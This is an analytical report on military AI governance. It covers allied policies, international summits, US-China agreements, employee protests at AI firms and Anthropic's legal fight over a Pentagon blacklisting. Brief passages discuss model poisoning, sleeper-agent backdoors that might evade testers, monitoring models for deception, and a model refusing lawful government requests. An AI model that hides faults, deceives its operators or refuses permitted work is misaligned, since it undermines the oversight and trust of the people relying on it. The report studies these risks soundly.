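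France has relied more on institutions. Its defence ethics committee advises the minister, who requested its opinion *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* but does not have to follow its advice. AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, has more influence. A 2024 decree created the agency and placed it directly under the minister, according to an instruction on its organisation from the French Ministry of the Armed Forces (2024). AMIAD coordinates the ministry's work on AI and manages a three-year agreement with the French company Mistral, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* (2026).

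The ministry promises AI that is trusted, ethical and secure, but the three challenges it sets itself in *L'IA enjeux de défense* are independent access to AI, computing power for classified work, and efficient organisation. Independence could help safety, because a ministry that controls its own models can keep using the version its testers approved, but the models still need testing. In January 2025, AMIAD's director made the familiar argument to the National Assembly that potential adversaries might adopt AI without asking the same ethical questions, and that France therefore had to be ready, according to Theatrum Belli's transcript of the hearing.

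NATO adopted six AI principles in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Apart from lawfulness, they closely follow the five the Pentagon adopted in 2020. NATO leaves its members to apply the principles. Its data and AI review board began work on a certification standard that could have turned them into a pass-or-fail test for AI systems. NATO hoped to finish the standard by the end of 2023, but JSP 936 still described it as under development in November 2024.

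| | Main requirements | Who decides | Force | Evidence of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Risk rating, separate test data, monitoring, withdrawal of unsafe systems | Depends on the rating, up to a minister | Binding on staff, but not a statute | First annual statements, with no count of refusals |
| Australia | Lawful use, individual accountability, controls that match the risk | Accountable individuals | Departmental policy | Too new to judge |
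| France | Trusted, ethical and secure AI | The minister, with AMIAD coordinating | Ministerial strategy, with advice on ethics | A working agency and a domestic supplier |
| NATO | Six principles | Each member state | Political commitment | Certification standard still unfinished in late 2024 |

AI principles have spread between allies. One practical reason, according to Stanley-Lockman, is that allied armies need to fight together. If one country believes that another's AI rests on weaker legal or ethical standards, its forces may be unable to share data or operate with the other's. A country with higher standards may also contribute less to a joint operation, and its allies may feel that it is leaving the danger to them.

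Procedures could spread in the same way. Before British forces use foreign AI, the responsible senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy and must have a statement of ethical assurance. If enough allies asked for such statements, American suppliers would have a reason to prepare them. (When Britain shares its own AI abroad, the officer only "should" check that the recipient will use it properly, and only as far as possible.)

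So far, though, American software has probably spread faster than anyone's rules for AI. In 2025, NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System only six months after setting out its requirements. A British officer who thought the system fell short of JSP 936 would have grounds to object, but would also be proposing to cut British staff off from software their allies share.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

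Wider international efforts have produced several texts but no binding rules. The US State Department launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Under the declaration, states should review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems throughout their life cycles and ensure people can switch them off. The November revision removed the February version's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

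The other track is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, South Korea the second in 2024 and Spain the third in February 2026.

| Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
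| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 at the summit, later 45 | No | No |

The REAIM totals for 2023 and 2024 come from RSIS (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report, states that China did not endorse the outcome of either earlier summit, but this seems to be true only of Seoul. The latest figure for 2026 comes from the list of endorsers in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The list includes Britain, France, Australia and Ukraine, even though Ukraine has more reason than most to want autonomous weapons quickly. Russia, Israel and India did not endorse the declaration.

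The 2026 text goes beyond a general call for responsibility. Dawn reports that its 20 principles include human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. States should also share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", which gives a secretive government an easy excuse not to. The text only "invites" states to do these things. Support may have fallen because the principles became more specific, or because earlier American support had brought other countries in, but the list of supporting countries doesn't show which.

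There is little sign that the summits caused the national rules. Britain adopted its principles in 2022, before the first summit, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons dates from 2012. Australia released its policy a month after the A Coruña meeting, but the document has a 2025 copyright notice, so officials had probably drafted most of it beforehand. The summits may be more useful to governments that have not started writing rules, since they can copy a list that others have already debated. Even that use is in doubt, because RSIS says it is unclear whether there will be a fourth summit.

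### What the United States and China agreed

China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons is narrower than it sounds. In 2018 China told United Nations weapons talks that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little. In a 2021 position paper, China also called for weapons to remain under human control.

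China usually prefers AI rules to come through the United Nations, which may partly explain why it has not joined the American declaration. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, proposes a UN-based system for AI in general. China has published little about who in its armed forces must approve an AI system, so its statements are even harder to compare with practice than British or American ones.

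In November 2024, presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). If one country's drone crossed the other's border, such a channel could help the other country find out quickly whether the crossing was deliberate.

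Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI, but he described the agreement in two ways. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The first version would apply to a single air strike, while the second might apply only to the order that starts a campaign.

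*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that China's account of the talks called for AI to be "always under human control". Control is a higher standard than involvement, since a person who approves a list without reading it is involved but has little control. Trump said only that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails". No written statement released after the talks included the agreement that Bessent described, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

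Both of Bessent's versions would have allowed the strike on Minab, because leaders chose to start the campaign and a person apparently approved the target. An agreement that could have prevented the strike would have to specify what a human must check before anyone fires, and how recently. It would also need a way for each country to verify the other's compliance. Neither armed force is likely to welcome verification, because records proving that a human made a decision would also reveal how its targeting works.

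## What employee protests have changed since Project Maven

Governments have made few binding promises about military AI, so some of the people who build it have tried to impose limits from inside their companies. They have signed letters, resigned, occupied offices and, in London, applied for union recognition. A protest influences safety if it changes how anyone tests, limits or uses an AI system. By that standard, a chief executive's apology doesn't count, and new principles count only if they stop the company from doing something.

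### Google and the drone videos

In 2018 Google had a contract worth a few million dollars to help Project Maven analyse video from military drones. Castelino (2018) explains in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that Google supplied computer vision, software that detects and identifies objects in images, to free human analysts for other tasks. Critics feared that the same technology would help lead to drones that strike without human approval. The technology was then much closer to a decision-support system than to an autonomous weapon.

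In April about 4,000 employees signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that the company "should not be in the business of war". The Software Ethics Casebook, an online collection of cases, quotes their demands that Google cancel Project Maven and draft, publicise and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They also rejected the argument that customers are responsible for how they use a product, writing that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies.

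About a dozen employees resigned in May. More than 1,000 academics and AI researchers signed a letter of support, which also raised the worry that Google might use the personal data of people worldwide for one country's military purposes. On 1 June a Google executive reportedly told staff that the company would not seek to extend its work on Maven. Six days later Pichai published a set of principles for Google's AI.

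Most of the principles were general, for example that AI should be socially beneficial, tested for safety and accountable to people. In the important passage, Google ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Pichai said Google would continue working with armed forces in other ways.

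| Demand in the 2018 letter | What Google did at the time | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel Project Maven | Finished its contract, which expired in March 2019 | The Pentagon uses successor software from Palantir |
| Promise never to build warfare technology | Ruled out weapons meant mainly to injure people, but kept other military work | Google dropped the promise in February 2025 |
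| Apply the promise to contractors | Promised only not to "design or deploy" such AI itself | No promise left to apply |
| Publicise the policy | Pichai posted it on 7 June 2018 | Google publishes principles that no longer contain the ban |
| Enforce the policy | Dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract | Google reviews contracts internally |

Google answered the signatories' main demand within about two months, but its new policy was narrower than the one they had asked for. The principal purpose of software that finds vehicles in drone video is arguably to sort video, so Google might have been able to accept a similar contract under the new rules.

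The principles had some effect. In 2018 Google dropped its bid for the large Pentagon cloud contract that Microsoft pursued. This counts as safety influence under the definition above, because for several years Google withheld its AI from some military uses it was otherwise free to support.

### After Google left

The protest changed much less for the Pentagon. Palantir took over Google's part of Maven, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. If Google's departure delayed the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, nobody has published an estimate of the delay.

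The protest may have influenced the Pentagon's ethical principles. The Defense Innovation Board began work on them within a few months of Google's announcement, partly to repair the Pentagon's ties with technology companies, and advisers with that aim are unlikely to have ignored Maven. But without an account from someone involved in that work, the evidence is circumstantial.

There is better evidence that the protest made some officials wary of Google. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that people in the Pentagon were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped a contract in 2018. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes the report, in which a former official added that some in the Trump administration feared Google might pull out again. A customer with that fear can either offer terms that engineers can accept or find suppliers who will not leave. With its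 any-lawful-use clause, the Pentagon has taken the second approach.

### Google's return to military work

Google began to rebuild its defence business well before it changed its AI principles. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from the principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

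By December 2025 Google's Gemini model was running on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for office work. In March 2026 Google added AI agents that the Pentagon's three million staff could use for unclassified tasks such as summarising meetings and building budgets.

Hassabis told DeepMind employees that the principles "haven't changed", according to Turner, who was a research scientist there. The company still decides whether the benefits of a project substantially outweigh the harms. Turner replied that a principle is something people commit to in advance, so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. Turner is right about this. Outsiders could at least try to check whether Google was building a weapon, but only Google knows how it weighs benefits against harms.

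The ban lasted six years and eight months. As with the Pentagon's voluntary commitments, leaders could withdraw it without anyone else's consent. The employees who had forced its adoption had no formal say in the decision to end it.

### Sit-ins at Google and Microsoft

The next large protest at Google was over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon signed in 2021 to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024, employees occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to demand that the company end the contract. Police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 20 more the following week, and Pichai told staff that the company was a business and not a place to debate politics.

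Nimbus continued, with no change in how Israel could use it. The demand was also much harder to meet than the one over Maven, because Google could let the Maven contract expire in 2018 but would have had to break the Nimbus contract. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, notes that under the Nimbus contract neither company could shut down its services in Israel or deny them to particular government bodies.

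Google has said that its work with Israel is not directed at sensitive or classified military workloads. But Breese points to training materials leaked in 2022 that described face detection and object tracking tools available to Israeli government departments, including the defence ministry.

Microsoft's employees had more success. In May 2025, after months of protests over its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft said a review had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Protesters then occupied the office of Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and the company fired several of them.

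On 25 September, however, Smith told staff that Microsoft had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, because its terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. This is a clear case of safety influence, since a company stopped one use of its product. Smith credited the Guardian's reporting. Employees had kept raising the issue, but their protests led to a change only after journalists found evidence of a use that broke Microsoft's rules.

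The change was limited. Microsoft kept selling other services to the Israeli military, and the Guardian reported that the unit had already moved its recordings and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud.

### Dissent at OpenAI

In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to give up its limits, roughly 800 employees of Google and 100 of OpenAI signed a joint letter supporting Anthropic. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

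The protest probably influenced safety. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a real guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of the text. It is hard to know how much credit employees deserve for this, because customers were leaving at the same time and Anthropic had just shown the public that a company could refuse.

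OpenAI's staff also had an unusually good alternative, since they could apply to a direct competitor that had kept the limits they wanted. Altman would have had reason to worry about losing them even if nobody had threatened to leave.

### Google's Pentagon deal

By then, Google's employees knew that the company was negotiating over classified work, and some tried to stop it. Turner thought Google would barely notice if 100 ordinary engineers left but could not easily replace its stars. Turner therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

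About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition to Dean in a day or two. In March, Dean, Turner and other Google employees signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that their signatures had added to some officials' doubts about Google. Those doubts might have slowed the negotiations, but they gave the officials no reason to accept stricter limits.

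Turner also used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal with contract language and an oversight system, and improved it with advice from experts on military and surveillance law. It would have forbidden autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body chosen by the chief scientist would have advised on contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud division, which sells to the Pentagon. The body could have delayed a deal by up to ten days but not vetoed it. Any decision by executives to overrule it would have appeared in an annual report to the company's AI staff.

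Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it, but they never gave Turner an evaluation. Their subordinates seemed enthusiastic but warned that an answer would take months.

On 27 April more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, sent Pichai a letter asking Google to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could not enforce any limits it negotiated, because it would be unable to see what anyone asked its model or what they did with the answers. Classified networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet or to Google's own systems. Reports that Google had signed the deal appeared almost at once.

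The deal allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for any lawful purpose, and outside experts consider its wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons unenforceable. Signatures passed 600 and reached about 1,000 by early May, according to Nolan. Google's leaders told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the US military. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company had never clearly announced the contract internally, and that many colleagues therefore didn't know about it.

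A few people resigned, including Turner and René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security at Google. Dean left in August, after Turner had published the essay, but has not publicly indicated that the deal was the reason. For *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently. Liguori stopped work the day after the announcement, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned in October. She told Breese that her work on useful civilian projects had been "building the nice face of the devil".

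None of this changed the contract. According to Turner, Google withdrew from bidding for a separate drone contract after an internal ethics review, but there is no public evidence that the protests caused the withdrawal. It suggests that the review can still stop an obvious weapons project, although it did not stop a contract under which Google cannot know what its model will be used for.

### The DeepMind union

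In May 2026 employees at DeepMind's London office tried a more formal approach, seeking union recognition. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union members there who voted supported the move. If recognised, the union would be the first at a leading AI laboratory. Only existing union members could vote, so the figure doesn't measure support among all staff at the office.

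The workers want Google to stop the US and Israeli armed forces from using its AI, to restore the 2018 ban on weapons and surveillance, and to set up an independent ethics oversight body. They also want each employee to have the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. The union has talked of "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks did not satisfy the employees. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report, describes how the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot. A union official complained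 that managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google replied that it had acted in good faith from the start.

No ballot had taken place by 1 December, when Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that one was coming soon. If the unions win, they will negotiate for 1,000 to 1,200 people. But Google argues that they could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, and could not decide which contracts the company accepts. British law gives this argument considerable support, because a union that wins recognition through the committee can normally compel an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Anything more needs the employer's agreement. Winning the ballot would therefore strengthen the staff's organisation but would not give them a say over Pentagon contracts.

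Employees have also gained a concession over their contracts. Liguori made public a clause in DeepMind's employment contracts that bars staff from disparaging the company for life. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticise Google, Breese reports. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) adds that Google will ease the terms for new employees.

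This has not yet influenced safety, since nobody is testing or using a system differently. It could do so, because a former engineer who knows that a model is unfit for military work can now describe the problem with less fear of a lawsuit. Official secrets laws would still apply to anything learned on a classified network.

### Why some protests worked

| Protest | Could staff easily be replaced? | Internal communication | Other suppliers | Press exposure | Main demand | Safety influence |
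|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven, 2018 | No | Open mailing lists and an internal social network | Yes | High | Cancel one contract and ban warfare technology | Yes, until 2025 |
| Google, Nimbus, 2024 | Mostly yes | More restricted | Yes | High, mainly about arrests and dismissals | End a contract that barred withdrawal | None known |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200, 2025 | Mostly yes | Unclear | Yes | High, about one specific use | End work for the Israeli military | Yes, for one unit |
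| OpenAI, 2026 | No | Unclear | Yes | High, with a customer boycott | Keep limits like Anthropic's | Probably |
| Google, Pentagon deal, 2026 | Mixed | Restricted, with the deal unannounced | Yes | Lower than for OpenAI | Refuse all classified work | None known |
| DeepMind union, 2026 | No | Union meetings and staff email | Yes | Growing | End military contracts and restore the 2018 ban | None so far |

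Two of the six protests clearly influenced safety, and a third probably did. Six cases are far too few to separate the causes, and several of these judgments are rough, but the cases count against some simple explanations.

Every company had competitors that could do the work, so the presence of other suppliers cannot explain why some companies gave way to protests. In 2018 Google gave up Maven even though another company could take it over. But executives can now use their competitors as an excuse. Nolan counts OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that have accepted terms like Google's.

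Scarce skills give protesting employees some leverage, but less than one might expect. A former Google employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and the hope of replacing engineers with AI have weakened staff across the industry. DeepMind is a partial exception. Steinhorn reports that it has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing researchers, who are hard to replace when models change so quickly. Yet DeepMind's researchers could not stop the Pentagon deal, while Microsoft gave in to protests over Unit 8200 even though it laid off thousands of people that year.

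Employees who are hard to replace also have less leverage when they must act together. Turner feared that if several senior researchers threatened to leave, Google could break up the group by offering some of them large bonuses to stay. The others would then see less point in resigning. This was another reason to rely on Dean, although the plan would fail if Dean decided against it.

Closing internal channels makes it harder for employees to gather support. The same former employee said that Google shut down many mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. Liguori told Breese that when she shared news articles about Nimbus on internal channels in 2025, moderators deleted any that contained the word "genocide". She also said that a senior manager refused to let her team discuss the contract at a meeting.

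The movement appears weaker, judging by the share of employees who signed. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had roughly 85,000 employees in early 2018, so about one in 20 signed the Maven letter. It had about 190,000 at the end of 2025, and the thousand people who had signed by May 2026 were about one in 190.

But restricted communication can't be the whole explanation, because Google's employees can still organise on a large scale. In July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections signed by 4,500 Google employees, more than had signed the Maven letter, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). It seems that either more employees will sign to protect their jobs than to oppose a military contract, or established unions are better at collecting signatures than informal groups.

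Press exposure matters most when it reveals a specific use that the company struggles to defend. Microsoft's employees had protested for months, but the company changed course only after the Guardian's report. The sit-ins over Nimbus also drew a lot of attention, but much of it went to the protesters. Journalists will rarely find evidence as good as the Guardian's on classified networks, because even the supplier does not know how the customer uses its model there.

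Specific demands help only if somebody has a reason to meet them. Turner's proposal was by far the most detailed of any in these protests, with clauses designed to survive negotiation, but Google's policy staff apparently never evaluated it. Turner had chosen not to speak to journalists during the campaign, out of fairness to Dean and others, so Google faced no public consequences for ignoring the proposal.

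The best explanation may be how much the company loses by giving way. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage has never been very direct, and comes from making a controversial project more trouble than it is worth. Maven was worth a few million dollars to Google. Microsoft cut off some services to one unit of one customer, and OpenAI renegotiated its deal and kept it. The Next Web estimates that Google would have given up a share of a classified market worth tens of billions. Google would also have risked the punishment that the Pentagon had just given Anthropic, and fewer employees were asking it to give way.

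If this is right, the union's demand that Google end all its military contracts is unlikely to succeed. Its demand for an individual right to refuse would be much easier for Google to meet, at least while few people used that right. The right would let employees avoid work they object to on moral grounds, but it would change a military system only if so many people with the necessary skills refused that the company could not staff the project.

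### When another company takes the work

Opponents of these protests argue that when a company withdraws, the work merely goes to a less careful one. The evidence partly supports this. No armed force in the six cases is known to have gone without the technology it wanted. Palantir replaced Google on Maven, and Unit 8200 reportedly turned to Amazon. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the proposed limits and that xAI would have supplied its model anyway.

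It is hard for staff to keep AI out of military use altogether, because the Pentagon needs only one supplier whose model is good enough. Six companies, including Google, had accepted any-lawful-use terms by early May 2026. If protesters had an 80 percent chance of persuading each one to refuse, independently of the others, the chance that all six would refuse would be about 26 percent (0.8⁶). If the chance for each company were 50 percent, the chance of all six refusing would be less than 2 percent.

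However, companies watch one another, so one company's decision can influence the others'. Turner thinks if Google had shown some independence earlier, it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Pentagon could do without one of those companies much more easily than without all three. The joint letter of February was a small step towards such a coalition, but OpenAI and Google still signed with the Pentagon.

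The objection also assumes that the careful company would use its position to make the military more careful. Turner doubts this, because Google kept negotiating in 2026 and obtained no binding limits. If careful suppliers behave this way, the Pentagon loses little when one leaves. OpenAI is a counterexample, since it stayed and seems to have obtained at least one real restriction, but only after protests from its employees and customers had made the first version of the deal embarrassing.

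It is hard to tell whether Palantir was less careful with Maven than Google would have been. A different supplier might have displayed the reported warnings about old intelligence more prominently before the strike on the school at Minab, but it probably could not have made the commanders act on them. Google's departure in 2018 therefore seems to have done little harm, and little good beyond keeping its own staff out of the work.

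Protesters face this objection mainly because they have asked companies to withdraw from military work. None of the six protests is known to have changed how anyone tests a military system, and only the Google campaign of 2026 came close to demanding better oversight as a condition of staying. Yet engineers know testing and monitoring best, and these are often the subjects their employers' customers understand least.

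Turner suggests that employees could, for example, demand that Google train military staff to monitor its model before running it on a classified network. DeepMind's safety plans rely partly on trained people checking a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. Google's staff can't do this on an air-gapped network, and Turner suspects that the Pentagon will have nobody trained to do it in their place. Under this demand, Google would keep the contract, so no rival would replace it, and the Pentagon would still choose its own lawful uses. Agreeing would also be in the Pentagon's interest, since a model that deceives its operators endangers the people who rely on it.

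## What happened when a company refused the Pentagon's terms

When Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, it had already accepted most of them. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used versions called Claude Gov, made for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for these versions was looser than the public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat either prohibition as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed its agreement in July 2025.

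### From negotiation to blacklist

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Between 4 December and 4 March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth's January order on any-lawful-use clauses must have made compromise harder.

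Amodei gave a different reason for each prohibition. He thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On 15 January he told Michael that the proposed limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise. He was less restrained in public, calling in an essay that month for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

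Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that its products endanger national security. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that the Pentagon needs it.

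Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

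The bombing of Iran began the following day, with Claude still part of the Maven Smart System. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two separate laws, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here". The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, which meant by the start of September. (The California court dates this order to 5 March and the appeals court to 6 March.)

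### Why an armed force might not want a supplier with a say

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also worried that later versions of Claude could contain hidden biases that the Pentagon would not find. He complained that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions and had turned hostile in the press during negotiations.

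Some of this rested on real events. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. They may have meant this as flexibility, but it's much easier for a commander to plan around a tool that never does a certain job than around one that does it only if somebody at the company answers the phone and agrees.

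Another episode followed the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, reports that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record named the contractor as Palantir and the operation as Maduro's capture. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company had no objection. Still, an officer who heard about the executive's questions could reasonably wonder whether Claude would be available for future operations.

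Claude had also refused government work before. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can look like questions about weapons. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a crew under attack wouldn't have the time to wait for a fix that a public health agency usually has.

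The best argument for the Pentagon's position does not depend on these incidents. People can honestly disagree about what a prohibition covers. A system that automatically fires at incoming missiles is autonomous, and it would be lethal if a target turned out to be a crewed aircraft, but few people would want a contract to delay it. Somebody has to decide such cases, and if the supplier does, its executives will be making military decisions without the information or responsibility that commanders have. A supplier may also change its limits. OpenAI and Google both abandoned limits on military work when it suited them, and a company could as easily add limits after an army had built its operations around the product.

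Someone who accepts this argument can still want both of Anthropic's prohibitions, but would ask Congress to enact them, so that they would apply to every supplier and courts would interpret them. The argument also gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed, but it is a much weaker reason to punish a company that had offered to leave.

### What Anthropic could do to a model in use

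Anthropic told the California court that it cannot access a Claude model once the Pentagon is running it, so it cannot read the prompts, change the model or turn it off. The model does not change with use, and Anthropic can only offer a new version to replace it. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new version before officials approve it, and Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

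Government lawyers offered no evidence against any of this, and the government's account of the danger changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, in a new declaration, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the lawyers had written that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", the possibility that Anthropic would secretly build its own moral judgments into a future version. They also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, but said they did not trust Anthropic.

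Poisoning is a more serious worry than the court suggested. Judge Rita Lin gave weight to the Pentagon's testing, which the government had not called inadequate. But "sleeper agent" experiments by Anthropic's own researchers suggest that a determined supplier might be able to hide a fault from testers. That risk applies to every supplier, including those that signed the Pentagon's terms and those whose staff might be working for a foreign power. The Pentagon would be better protected if it kept the old version until it trusted the new one, and had a second supplier, as CNAS recommends.

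Ordinary refusals are more likely to cause trouble than sabotage. Claude Gov's monitoring system gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything. However, Anthropic trains its models to follow certain values, and that training could make a model refuse a lawful order that resembled something harmful, even if nobody intended it to. This possibility, rather than that of a hidden switch, persuaded the appeals court.

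### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress lets only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, review decisions under one of them. In California, Judge Lin suspended all the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation it was reviewing, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

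| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, first passed in 2010 | Section 4713 of Title 41, passed in 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
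| Did Anthropic qualify? | No | Yes |
| Main reason for the Pentagon's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of an essential contract term |
| Was it lawful to act before hearing Anthropic? | No | Yes |
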